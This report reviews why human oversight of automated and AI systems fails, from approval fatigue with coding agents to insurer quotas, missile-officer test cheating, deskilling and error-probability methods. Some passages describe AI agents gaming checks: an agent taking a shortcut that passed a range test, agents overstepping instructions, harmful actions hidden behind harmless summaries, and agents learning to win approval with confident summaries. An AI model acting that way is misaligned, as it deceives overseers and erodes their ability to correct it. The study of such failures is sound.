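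In a *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* submitted to the US Senate, Bonnie Castillo (2023), then head of National Nurses United, wrote that AI companies and hospitals regularly claim that clinicians are liable for any harm because clinicians have the right to override the software, while limiting clinicians' ability to understand how it works. Castillo was arguing for new legal protections and cited no cases. But if nurses believe they are liable even when they follow the AI, they have less reason to defer to it than Surden's judge, and more reason to leave the decision to a doctor, as Beebe believed the rules required.

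## When do overseers follow the procedure but not its purpose?

Overseers who fear blame have a reason to complete every required step of a check, because a record of those steps protects them. They have less reason to make sure the check would catch an error. Formal compliance means carrying out the required steps of a check without serving its purpose. For example, a developer whose company requires approval of each command an AI agent runs complies formally by clicking "approve" without reading the command. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh write that a human in the loop can "exist formally while failing substantively".

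Overseers may follow the procedure but not its purpose because they have too many items to review, because their employer rewards them for agreeing with the system, or because they resent the job and do only what the rules require. Skipping a check can also be a sensible choice for overseers who are paid little for the effort it takes. The record looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ, since threatening overwhelmed overseers with discipline will not give them time to read.

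Sometimes the procedure is too narrow to serve its purpose. In one of Passi and Singh's examples, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the researchers' range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. A reviewer told to confirm that the number was in range would have followed the instructions and missed the shortcut.

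### Too many requests to read

Examining how an agent reached its answer takes time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. An overseer with ten such tasks an hour could sign off on all of them but would have time to read only two of the logs.

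Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop looking closely at requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and the company later reported the 97% figure cited above. The increase could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

An overseer who approves almost every request may still be reviewing carefully, since most requests may be sound. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI model, which cannot get tired, that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. The reviewing model can grant or refuse that permission in place of the user. It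 approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, but refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

The AI reviewer therefore approved a larger share of ordinary requests than Claude Code's users did. It also refused a far larger share of dangerous requests than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6%. The comparison is rough because the companies used different dangerous requests and because users had already approved the real requests in OpenAI's sample. But it shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of a review.

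A change in performance on the same task over time is better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that its testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect could both contribute to this drop. Part of it may also come from differences between testers, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

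Developers report a mixture of care and habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests.

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
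| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

Developers could approve 97% of prompts and still catch most of the dangerous ones if they save their attention for risky requests. But Anthropic's testers did not manage this, even though the commands they approved were clearly dangerous. People may overestimate how reliably they notice requests that need a closer look.

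*From Delegation to Action Approval* provides some evidence that such lapses do not come from general carelessness. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This may be sensible for harmless actions, but developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who did not, so knowing the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it.

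Even an overseer who reads every word of a request cannot always judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and links 105 of them to user review. In 80, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, which a developer cannot tell from the prompt alone.

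Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Users technically authorised these commands, but before knowing what they would be.

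Giving people more control over the rules may not improve oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked fewer actions that went beyond their requests than those who decided on each action individually. The rule writers had mostly told the system to ask them when the time came, and then approved most of the excessive actions.

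Attackers could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down with requests or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

### Staying within 1% of a prediction

Even overseers who have time to review each case may not use their own judgement if their employer measures them by how closely they agree with the system. A prominent case involves naviHealth, which manages the care of older Americans who leave hospital but still need rehabilitation, often in a nursing home. It works for insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the government's traditional Medicare. One of these insurers is UnitedHealthcare, whose parent company, UnitedHealth Group, acquired naviHealth in 2020.

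NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. In 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated how insurers used these predictions. They found that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1% (summarised in Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). Employees faced dismissal if they did not follow the predictions closely, according to STAT's account of the investigation for the Online Journalism Awards.

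A 1% margin leaves case managers almost no room for judgement. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days, and 1% of that is four hours. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day, though this was in 2019, before the reported 1% target. STAT describes the target as an overall one, so case managers could presumably have let one patient stay longer if others left early. If it applied to each manager's whole caseload, a manager with 50 such patients would have had about eight extra days to divide among them.

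The case managers still handled each case, so their records would show human involvement. But if they had to meet the target, they could not act on most of their disagreements with the algorithm. The target would also make the algorithm look accurate, because when staff end coverage close to the predicted day, the length of covered stays matches the predictions whether or not patients have recovered.

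UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that UnitedHealth did not use nH Predict to decide coverage, but relied on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. That may accurately describe the formal procedure, but it does not rule out pressure on the employees who carried it out.

The Senate inquiry adds evidence from the insurers' own documents. UnitedHealthcare initially denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. However, these figures cover admissions, not the length of stay that the reported target concerned, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions. The subcommittee majority staff's report does not independently confirm the target, because it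 cites STAT's articles on performance goals for reviewers.

A rise in denials can also have an innocent explanation. UnitedHealthcare tested another model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviews became faster and denials rose. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviews had missed. If so, the model improved the reviews, but the company was judging its own system.

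Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to end or refuse care without properly assessing each patient's needs. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the widely quoted "90% error rate" to the same lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate cannot show how many of the other denials were wrong.

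Federal inspectors later found a similar pattern in decisions about admission. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7%. These rates suggest that many first reviews were inadequate, although some appeals may have succeeded because doctors supplied better records. The inspectors did not examine the 1% target.

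The lawsuit may eventually provide better evidence. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. But the court refused the families' request for documents about employees' incentives to use the algorithm, which might have been the most direct evidence of whether staff felt free to disagree with it.

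### Perfect scores in the nuclear missile force

A test of overseers' skill can become a formality too. The clearest example comes from US Air Force officers who stood ready to launch nuclear missiles. Like many overseers, they spent long, quiet shifts preparing for an event that might never happen, though they were not checking an automated system. The Air Force had no real launches to judge them by, so it relied on inspections and monthly tests.

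In early 2014 the Air Force revealed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing test answers. Investigators had found the material on officers' phones while looking into suspected drug offences. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the official investigation examined 88 cases and substantiated 79, some involving officers who had only known about the cheating and not reported it. Messages on the phones suggested that the cheating went back to November 2011.

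The officers cheated to get 100%. The pass mark was 90%, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the investigation, said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. Some commanders decided promotions by test scores alone, and officers believed that any error could end their careers. The Observer-Reporter quotes the investigation's finding that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" improper help for officers who might fall short.

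The low status of missile officers' work made perfect scores more valuable to them. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014) reports that the work had none of the glamour of flying a fighter jet, and that many officers tried to become instructors, which required perfect scores.

This standard was unrealistic. Suppose a monthly test has 20 questions and an officer has a 99% chance of answering each one correctly. The officer has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of a perfect score on one test, but only a 9% chance (0.99²⁴⁰) of 12 in a row. If most officers in a unit have perfect scores all year, the scores probably reflect something other than what they know. Commanders also cannot use those scores to tell the best officers from the weaker ones or to see who needs more training. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept people from identifying and correcting their weaknesses.

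Other checks also produced good results during the cheating. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Malmstrom unit passed an inspection in October 2013 with what its commander called "a perfect score", two months after failing one. The inspection may have measured real skill, since being able to carry out a procedure is different from knowing test answers. Wilson also said the cheating had never put the safety of the nuclear force at risk, but the compromised tests could not support that claim, and the Air Force had an interest in reassuring the public.

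There is less evidence that tedium contributed. Crews stood 24-hour watches, and a small RAND study that the Associated Press reported in 2013 found signs of burnout among launch officers. After the scandal, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said she had found "spotty morale" and micromanagement at every missile base. Boredom and poor morale may have made officers more eager to leave or less committed to the rules, but investigators put more weight on the pressure for perfect scores.

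An employer could create the same pressure among AI overseers by planting errors in the material they review and punishing every miss. Overseers might then warn one another about the planted errors, and the employer would see high detection rates that did not measure how many real errors the overseers caught.

### Disaffection and sabotage

Unlike the launch officers, who broke rules to appear perfect, disaffected workers may do exactly what their instructions require but withhold the extra effort and judgement that the work normally depends on, as employees do in a work-to-rule protest. An overseer could do this by filling in every box on a form but ignoring a suspicious output that the form does not cover.

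This withdrawal of effort can affect results even when people still turn up for work. In *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (2006), the economist Alexandre Mas studied pay disputes in New Jersey in which an arbitrator had to choose between the police union's offer and the employer's. When the police lost, arrest rates fell and reported crime rose, compared with when they won. The officers still worked their shifts, so attendance records would not have shown the change.

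Cynicism, the belief that an employer lacks integrity, may have a similar effect over a longer period. Psychologists often measure a related attitude, cynical detachment from work, as part of burnout. Michelle Salyers and colleagues (2017) combined 82 studies of about 210,000 healthcare workers and found that burnout had a correlation of −0.26 with quality of care and −0.23 with safety. Burnout therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in safety. Even this may overstate its effect, because many of the studies measured people's perceptions of safety, and burnt-out staff may judge their workplace more harshly.

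Sabotage goes further, because the person intends to cause harm. A resentful overseer might approve an output they know is faulty, or reject sound ones to make the system look useless. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Reeshad Dalal found a correlation of −0.32 between voluntary helpfulness at work and counterproductive behaviour, a broad category that includes sabotage. People who help less are therefore somewhat more likely to behave counterproductively, but the link is too weak for an employer to assume that an overseer who does the bare minimum is also a saboteur.

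None of these studies involved people checking AI, and very little research on disaffection does. Judging by the general findings, some resentful overseers will probably put in less effort, but we can't estimate from those findings how many errors they would miss as a result. Deliberate misses would be especially hard to count because they look like accidental ones.

### Which records could reveal it?

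An organisation that wants to detect formal compliance has several records to choose from, but overseers or their managers can manipulate each of them.

| Record | Warning sign | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review times | Approvals faster than anyone could read the item | Leave the item open before approving it |
| Rejection rates | Almost no rejections over a long period | Reject a few harmless outputs |
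| Written reasons | The same wording in many different cases | Ask a chatbot to vary the wording |
| Permission settings | Broad rules that skip the check | Click through each prompt without reading it |
| Seeded errors | Misses of obvious faults | Share the answers or learn to recognise the seeds |
| Appeals | Frequent reversals | Discourage appeals |

A pattern of quick approvals can reveal careless oversight better than a single one can. *From Delegation to Action Approval* looked for a similar pattern in its own survey, which paid $6 for a valid response. After removing people who failed attention checks and other invalid responses, the researchers had 379 responses from people recruited mainly through social media. The completion times fell into two groups, one much faster than the other. The researchers set a cutoff of 13 minutes between the groups and discarded the 251 faster responses,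 about two-thirds of the total. An employer could look for a similar cluster of very fast approvals, but overseers who knew the cutoff could wait until it passed before approving.

Writing a reason takes more effort than clicking, but chatbots now make written reasons easy to fake. One of the survey responses that the researchers later excluded contained an answer that began, "A strong survey response would be:", and it would have been harder to catch if the respondent had deleted those words.

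Appeals have the advantage of coming from people with a reason to look for errors, but an organisation can lower its reversal rate without improving its decisions. Documents in the Senate inquiry show that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using AI to predict which denials patients would appeal. Its stated goal was to make the correct decision earlier. An insurer could use such predictions to re-examine its weakest denials. But if it corrected only the denials that patients were likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall while patients who were unlikely to appeal still went without care.

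Several records are harder to game than one. An overseer who leaves each item open for a minute without checking it will have review times that look thorough, but will still miss seeded errors unless a colleague has passed on the answers, as the officers at Malmstrom did.

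## How much does training protect an overseer, and how fast does skill fade?

An overseer with enough time and motivation can still miss a fault because they lack the skill to recognise it. Employers usually respond with training. But people learn to recognise faults in work largely by doing the work themselves, and overseers get less of that practice because a machine now does most of the work.

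### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

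Taking over from automation requires skill. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output by hand brings it smoothly to the new level with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may handle the controls like a novice. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

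Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge argues that classroom lessons cannot replace practice, since people build this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no time to do so.

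The problem may have gone unnoticed in early automated plants because their operators had learned to run the process by hand before it was automated. Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators would not have those skills. The most successful automation might therefore require the most spending on training, because it rarely needs operators to step in.

Many developers who now supervise coding agents learned to program without AI, so they are in the same position as those early operators. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did. Beginners who let agents write most of their code may never reach that level of skill.

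### How quickly do unused skills fade?

Bainbridge gave no rate of decline. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 studies of skills that people had learned and then stopped using. People lost almost nothing at first, but after more than a year the average person performed 1.4 standard deviations worse, below about 92% of people straight after training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

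Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference in 2014, when they asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

These studies did not involve AI, and an overseer who reads an agent's code every day still uses part of a programmer's skill. But if the pattern carries over, overseers will lose the ability to diagnose a problem before the ability to carry out a familiar response.

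### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

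Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in 648 colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%.

This comparison cannot separate a loss of skill from other causes of the fall in detection. Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas, so the doctors may have missed more of them or there may have been fewer to find. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients could still have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest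 rates, as we would expect if those centres had had an unusually good three months beforehand.

Even if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they had probably not forgotten how to find them. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

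In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the table's percentages are comparable only within each row.

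| Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection without AI, during or after its use |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore be a temporary effect of relying on AI. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports no decline in unaided detection over three years at a centre that had AI in half its endoscopy units, though growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

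The Polish and Norwegian results also conflict less than they seem to, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. AI may weaken doctors' unaided detection, but these studies do not establish that it does, or how long any loss would last.

### Does supervising agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. The table lists the main steps of their argument and the kind of evidence behind each.

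| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can review, so people approve requests by habit | Direct, from people who use agents |
| Overseers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests | Direct, from developers who supervise coding agents |
| Overseers practise difficult thinking less and get worse at it | Mostly by analogy with other uses of AI, such as essay writing |
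| Overseers lose track of the situation and struggle to take over | Mostly by analogy with older automation |
| Careless approvals teach AI systems to win approval more easily | A prediction, based partly on research into flattering chatbots |

The last step would create a feedback loop. Suppose a tired developer approves an agent's work because its summary sounds confident. If the company trains the agent on that approval as a sign of success, the agent may learn to write more confident summaries, which developers check even less. This could happen without anyone intending it, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a potential loop.

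There is good evidence that people often supervise agents badly, but weaker evidence that supervising agents makes them worse at it. The paper cites no experiment that tested how well people caught an agent's errors before and after months of supervision. It does cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but they may have been thinking less about the essay without any lasting loss of ability.

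Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge results, while people using an agent must authorise actions partway through a plan. This difference explains why supervising agents is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Experience alone may not be enough, though, since frequent users of AI agents did no better than others in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

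### Teaching people that AI makes mistakes

The simplest training explains how AI works and warns that it can be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including lessons on evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

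| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group got only about 62% of the other diagnoses right. The training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. But every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice and not the harm of bad advice.

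A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training a similar task with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgements of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. Unlike a general warning that some advice is wrong, the ratings could help doctors see which advice to doubt.

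### Practising with failures

People may take a warning more seriously once they have seen the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system. They told all participants that the automated aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

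Training seems to protect people only against the kind of failure they practise with. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the system's diagnoses any more carefully and were no better at avoiding commission errors.

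This makes it harder to train people to oversee AI, which can fail in many ways. A developer who has practised catching an agent that deletes files may be no better at noticing when it has misread a requirement. Training with varied failures might help, but these experiments did not test that.

The experiments with failures also do not show how long the benefit lasts. The programmers who became more careful after a visible failure may have relaxed after one correct task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review of older automation that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the experiments suggest that training can still reduce some of the resulting errors.

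### Practising under stress

Overseers may also need to practise under the conditions they will have to act in. Stress-exposure training first explains how stress affects people, then teaches them ways to cope, and finally has them practise under gradually increasing pressure. A safety driver might first learn to take control on an empty track, then practise with alarms, traffic and less warning.

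A 1996 meta-analysis by Teri Saunders and colleagues covered 37 studies and 1,837 participants. It found that stress inoculation training, a closely related method, reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. James Driskell and colleagues later found that the benefits of stress training carried over to a new task and a new source of stress. These studies did not involve supervising AI, and most training cannot reproduce the danger of a real emergency. The method is more likely to help overseers who freeze or fumble a shutdown than to help those who never notice the fault.

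### The Patriot crews of 2003

Training can also make oversight worse if it teaches people to trust the system too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that three airmen died and a third aircraft narrowly escaped. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar, and the crew accepted that classification and fired.

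A US Defense Science Board task force that examined the Patriot's performance wrote, in a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, that the system ran largely automatically and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". This approach made sense for the heavy missile attacks the Patriot's designers had in mind, when hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, the crews also had to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft.

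Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing on lessons from the incidents mentioned "atrophied" air-defence skills. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the head of the Army's air defence branch asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate in 2004. He was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

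John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, had decades of experience with the Patriot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the crew has the authority to stop it but doesn't know enough to tell when they should. His work on Patriot training distinguishes routine expertise, the ability to carry out practised drills, from adaptive expertise, the ability to handle situations the drills don't cover. A crew may be fast and accurate in drills but still not recognise that the system has misidentified an aircraft.

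Better training might not have saved the aircraft. The task force also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly" and that Patriot batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft. Even a skilled crew would have had little evidence against the Patriot system's classification and very little time to look for it.

### Practising without the AI

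To preserve the skills that automation erodes, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors do some routine or simulated work with the AI switched off, and that hospitals measure how well the doctors perform with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who supervise AI agents regularly work unaided.

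These proposals fit the evidence that unused skills fade, but none of this research tested whether unaided practice helps people catch an AI's errors. Unaided practice also means giving up any improvement the AI brings. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they used it, while the experienced doctors did about equally well either way. Switching the AI off would therefore reduce detection most among the doctors who still have the most to learn. Simulated cases would let them practise without putting patients at risk.

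Warnings and general lessons about AI are unlikely to help overseers much. Practice with failures has better experimental support, but mainly for the kinds of failure that people practise. People cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. An overseer has to know the work well enough to notice such faults, and practising it without the AI is the most plausible way to keep that knowledge.

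## Can the risk of human failure be calculated?

Engineers assessing the risk of an accident at a nuclear plant use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how likely its operators are to make a mistake. HRA methods start with a base error probability for a kind of task and multiply it by factors for conditions such as time pressure, stress, training and fitness for work. An employer could in principle do the same for an overseer of AI, but there is less evidence behind the factors than their precision suggests.

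### A worked example

SPAR-H is a simplified method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It covers eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes (including management and workplace culture). It treats diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) separately from action (doing it).

Suppose an overseer has to recognise a fault and shut a system down. The overseer is under high stress, poorly trained and tired, and works for a badly run organisation. The table uses the factors in the NRC's 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883.

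| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Base error probability | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| High stress | ×2 | ×2 |
| Low experience or training | ×10 | ×3 |
| Degraded fitness | ×5 | ×5 |
| Poor work processes | ×2 | ×5 |
| Combined factor | 200 | 150 |
| Base × combined factor | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| After correction | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Multiplying the diagnosis figures gives an error probability of 200%, which is impossible. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, the manual therefore tells analysts to use a different formula:

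HEP = N·F/(N(F − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N is the base probability and F is the combined factor. For diagnosis, the formula gives 2/2.99, or about 0.67. It multiplies the odds of an error by F, instead of its probability, so odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99. The analyst then adds the probabilities for diagnosis and action to get this overseer's chance of failure, about 80%.

The correction keeps the result below 100%, but it can also make stress appear to have almost no effect. For an overseer whose only problems are poor training and degraded fitness, plain multiplication gives a 50% chance of a diagnosis error. High stress should double that, but as the third bad condition it triggers the correction, and the result is only 50.3%.

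### Where the factors come from

The SPAR-H manual does not clearly explain where its factors come from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007), written by two of the method's developers, traces most of them to THERP, a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. For example, the base probability of 0.01 is THERP's figure for control room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose a problem after alarms sound.

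Where THERP had no suitable figure, the developers used other methods or their own judgement. In 1995 they multiplied the error probability by 10 for poor teamwork, because they thought it was about as bad as poor training or missing procedures. They later widened this condition to "work processes" and cut the factor to 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. THERP gives a 25% probability of a diagnosis error under extreme stress, while SPAR-H gives 5% if everything else is normal. Few data exist to show which figure is more accurate.

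Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may overlap and may not multiply as SPAR-H assumes. If an overseer is tired and stressed because the workplace is badly run, for example, the method could count one problem three times. They write that the approach "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates".

HEART, a method proposed in 1985 for use in any industry, lists 38 conditions and gives a maximum factor for each. The analyst decides how much of the maximum applies. Unlike SPAR-H, it lists low morale as a separate condition, but with a factor of only 1.2. Its original factor for high emotional stress was 1.3.

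*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) checked these factors against later research. Williams created HEART, so this was not an independent review. Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers, abstracts and web sources, and found 180 papers with usable error counts and at least ten participants in each condition. Only a few measured the effect of stress, and the increases in errors they reported ranged from 2% to 120%. Bell and Williams raised the stress factor to 2 until better evidence appears, and left the factor for morale unchanged.

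| Condition | SPAR-H factor for diagnosis | HEART maximum factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 2 if high, 5 if extreme | 2 |
| Poor training or experience | 10 | 3 for inexperience, 17 for an unfamiliar task |
| Fatigue | 5 for degraded fitness | 1.2 for each 24 hours of lost sleep |
| Time pressure | 10 if time is barely adequate | 11 |
| Low morale | No separate factor | 1.2 |
| Boredom | No separate factor | 1.4 |

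For the overseer in the example, HEART's factors for stress, inexperience, a night without sleep and low morale multiply to about 8.6. Applied to SPAR-H's base probability of 1%, they give an error probability of 8.6%, compared with SPAR-H's 67% for diagnosis. If the analyst judges the task unfamiliar to the overseer and replaces the inexperience factor of 3 with the unfamiliarity factor of 17, the result is 49%. A full analysis would use HEART's own base probabilities, so its result could differ further.

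The estimates disagree partly because "degraded fitness" can mean more than a lost night's sleep. But no single factor for fatigue is likely to be right for every task. After a night awake, the military personnel who searched sonar images missed only about 5% more of their main targets than when rested, while sleep loss roughly doubled errors on some trials of the replanning experiment.

HEART's low factors for morale and stress are therefore weak evidence that these conditions matter little. Bell and Williams say that qualitative research could justify a higher factor for stress, but that nobody knows how much higher. They also call for more research on meaningless work, because technology is making some jobs more boring. HRA mostly models people who are trying to do the job, so it is a poor guide to a disaffected overseer who approves everything without looking.

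### Testing the predictions on real crews

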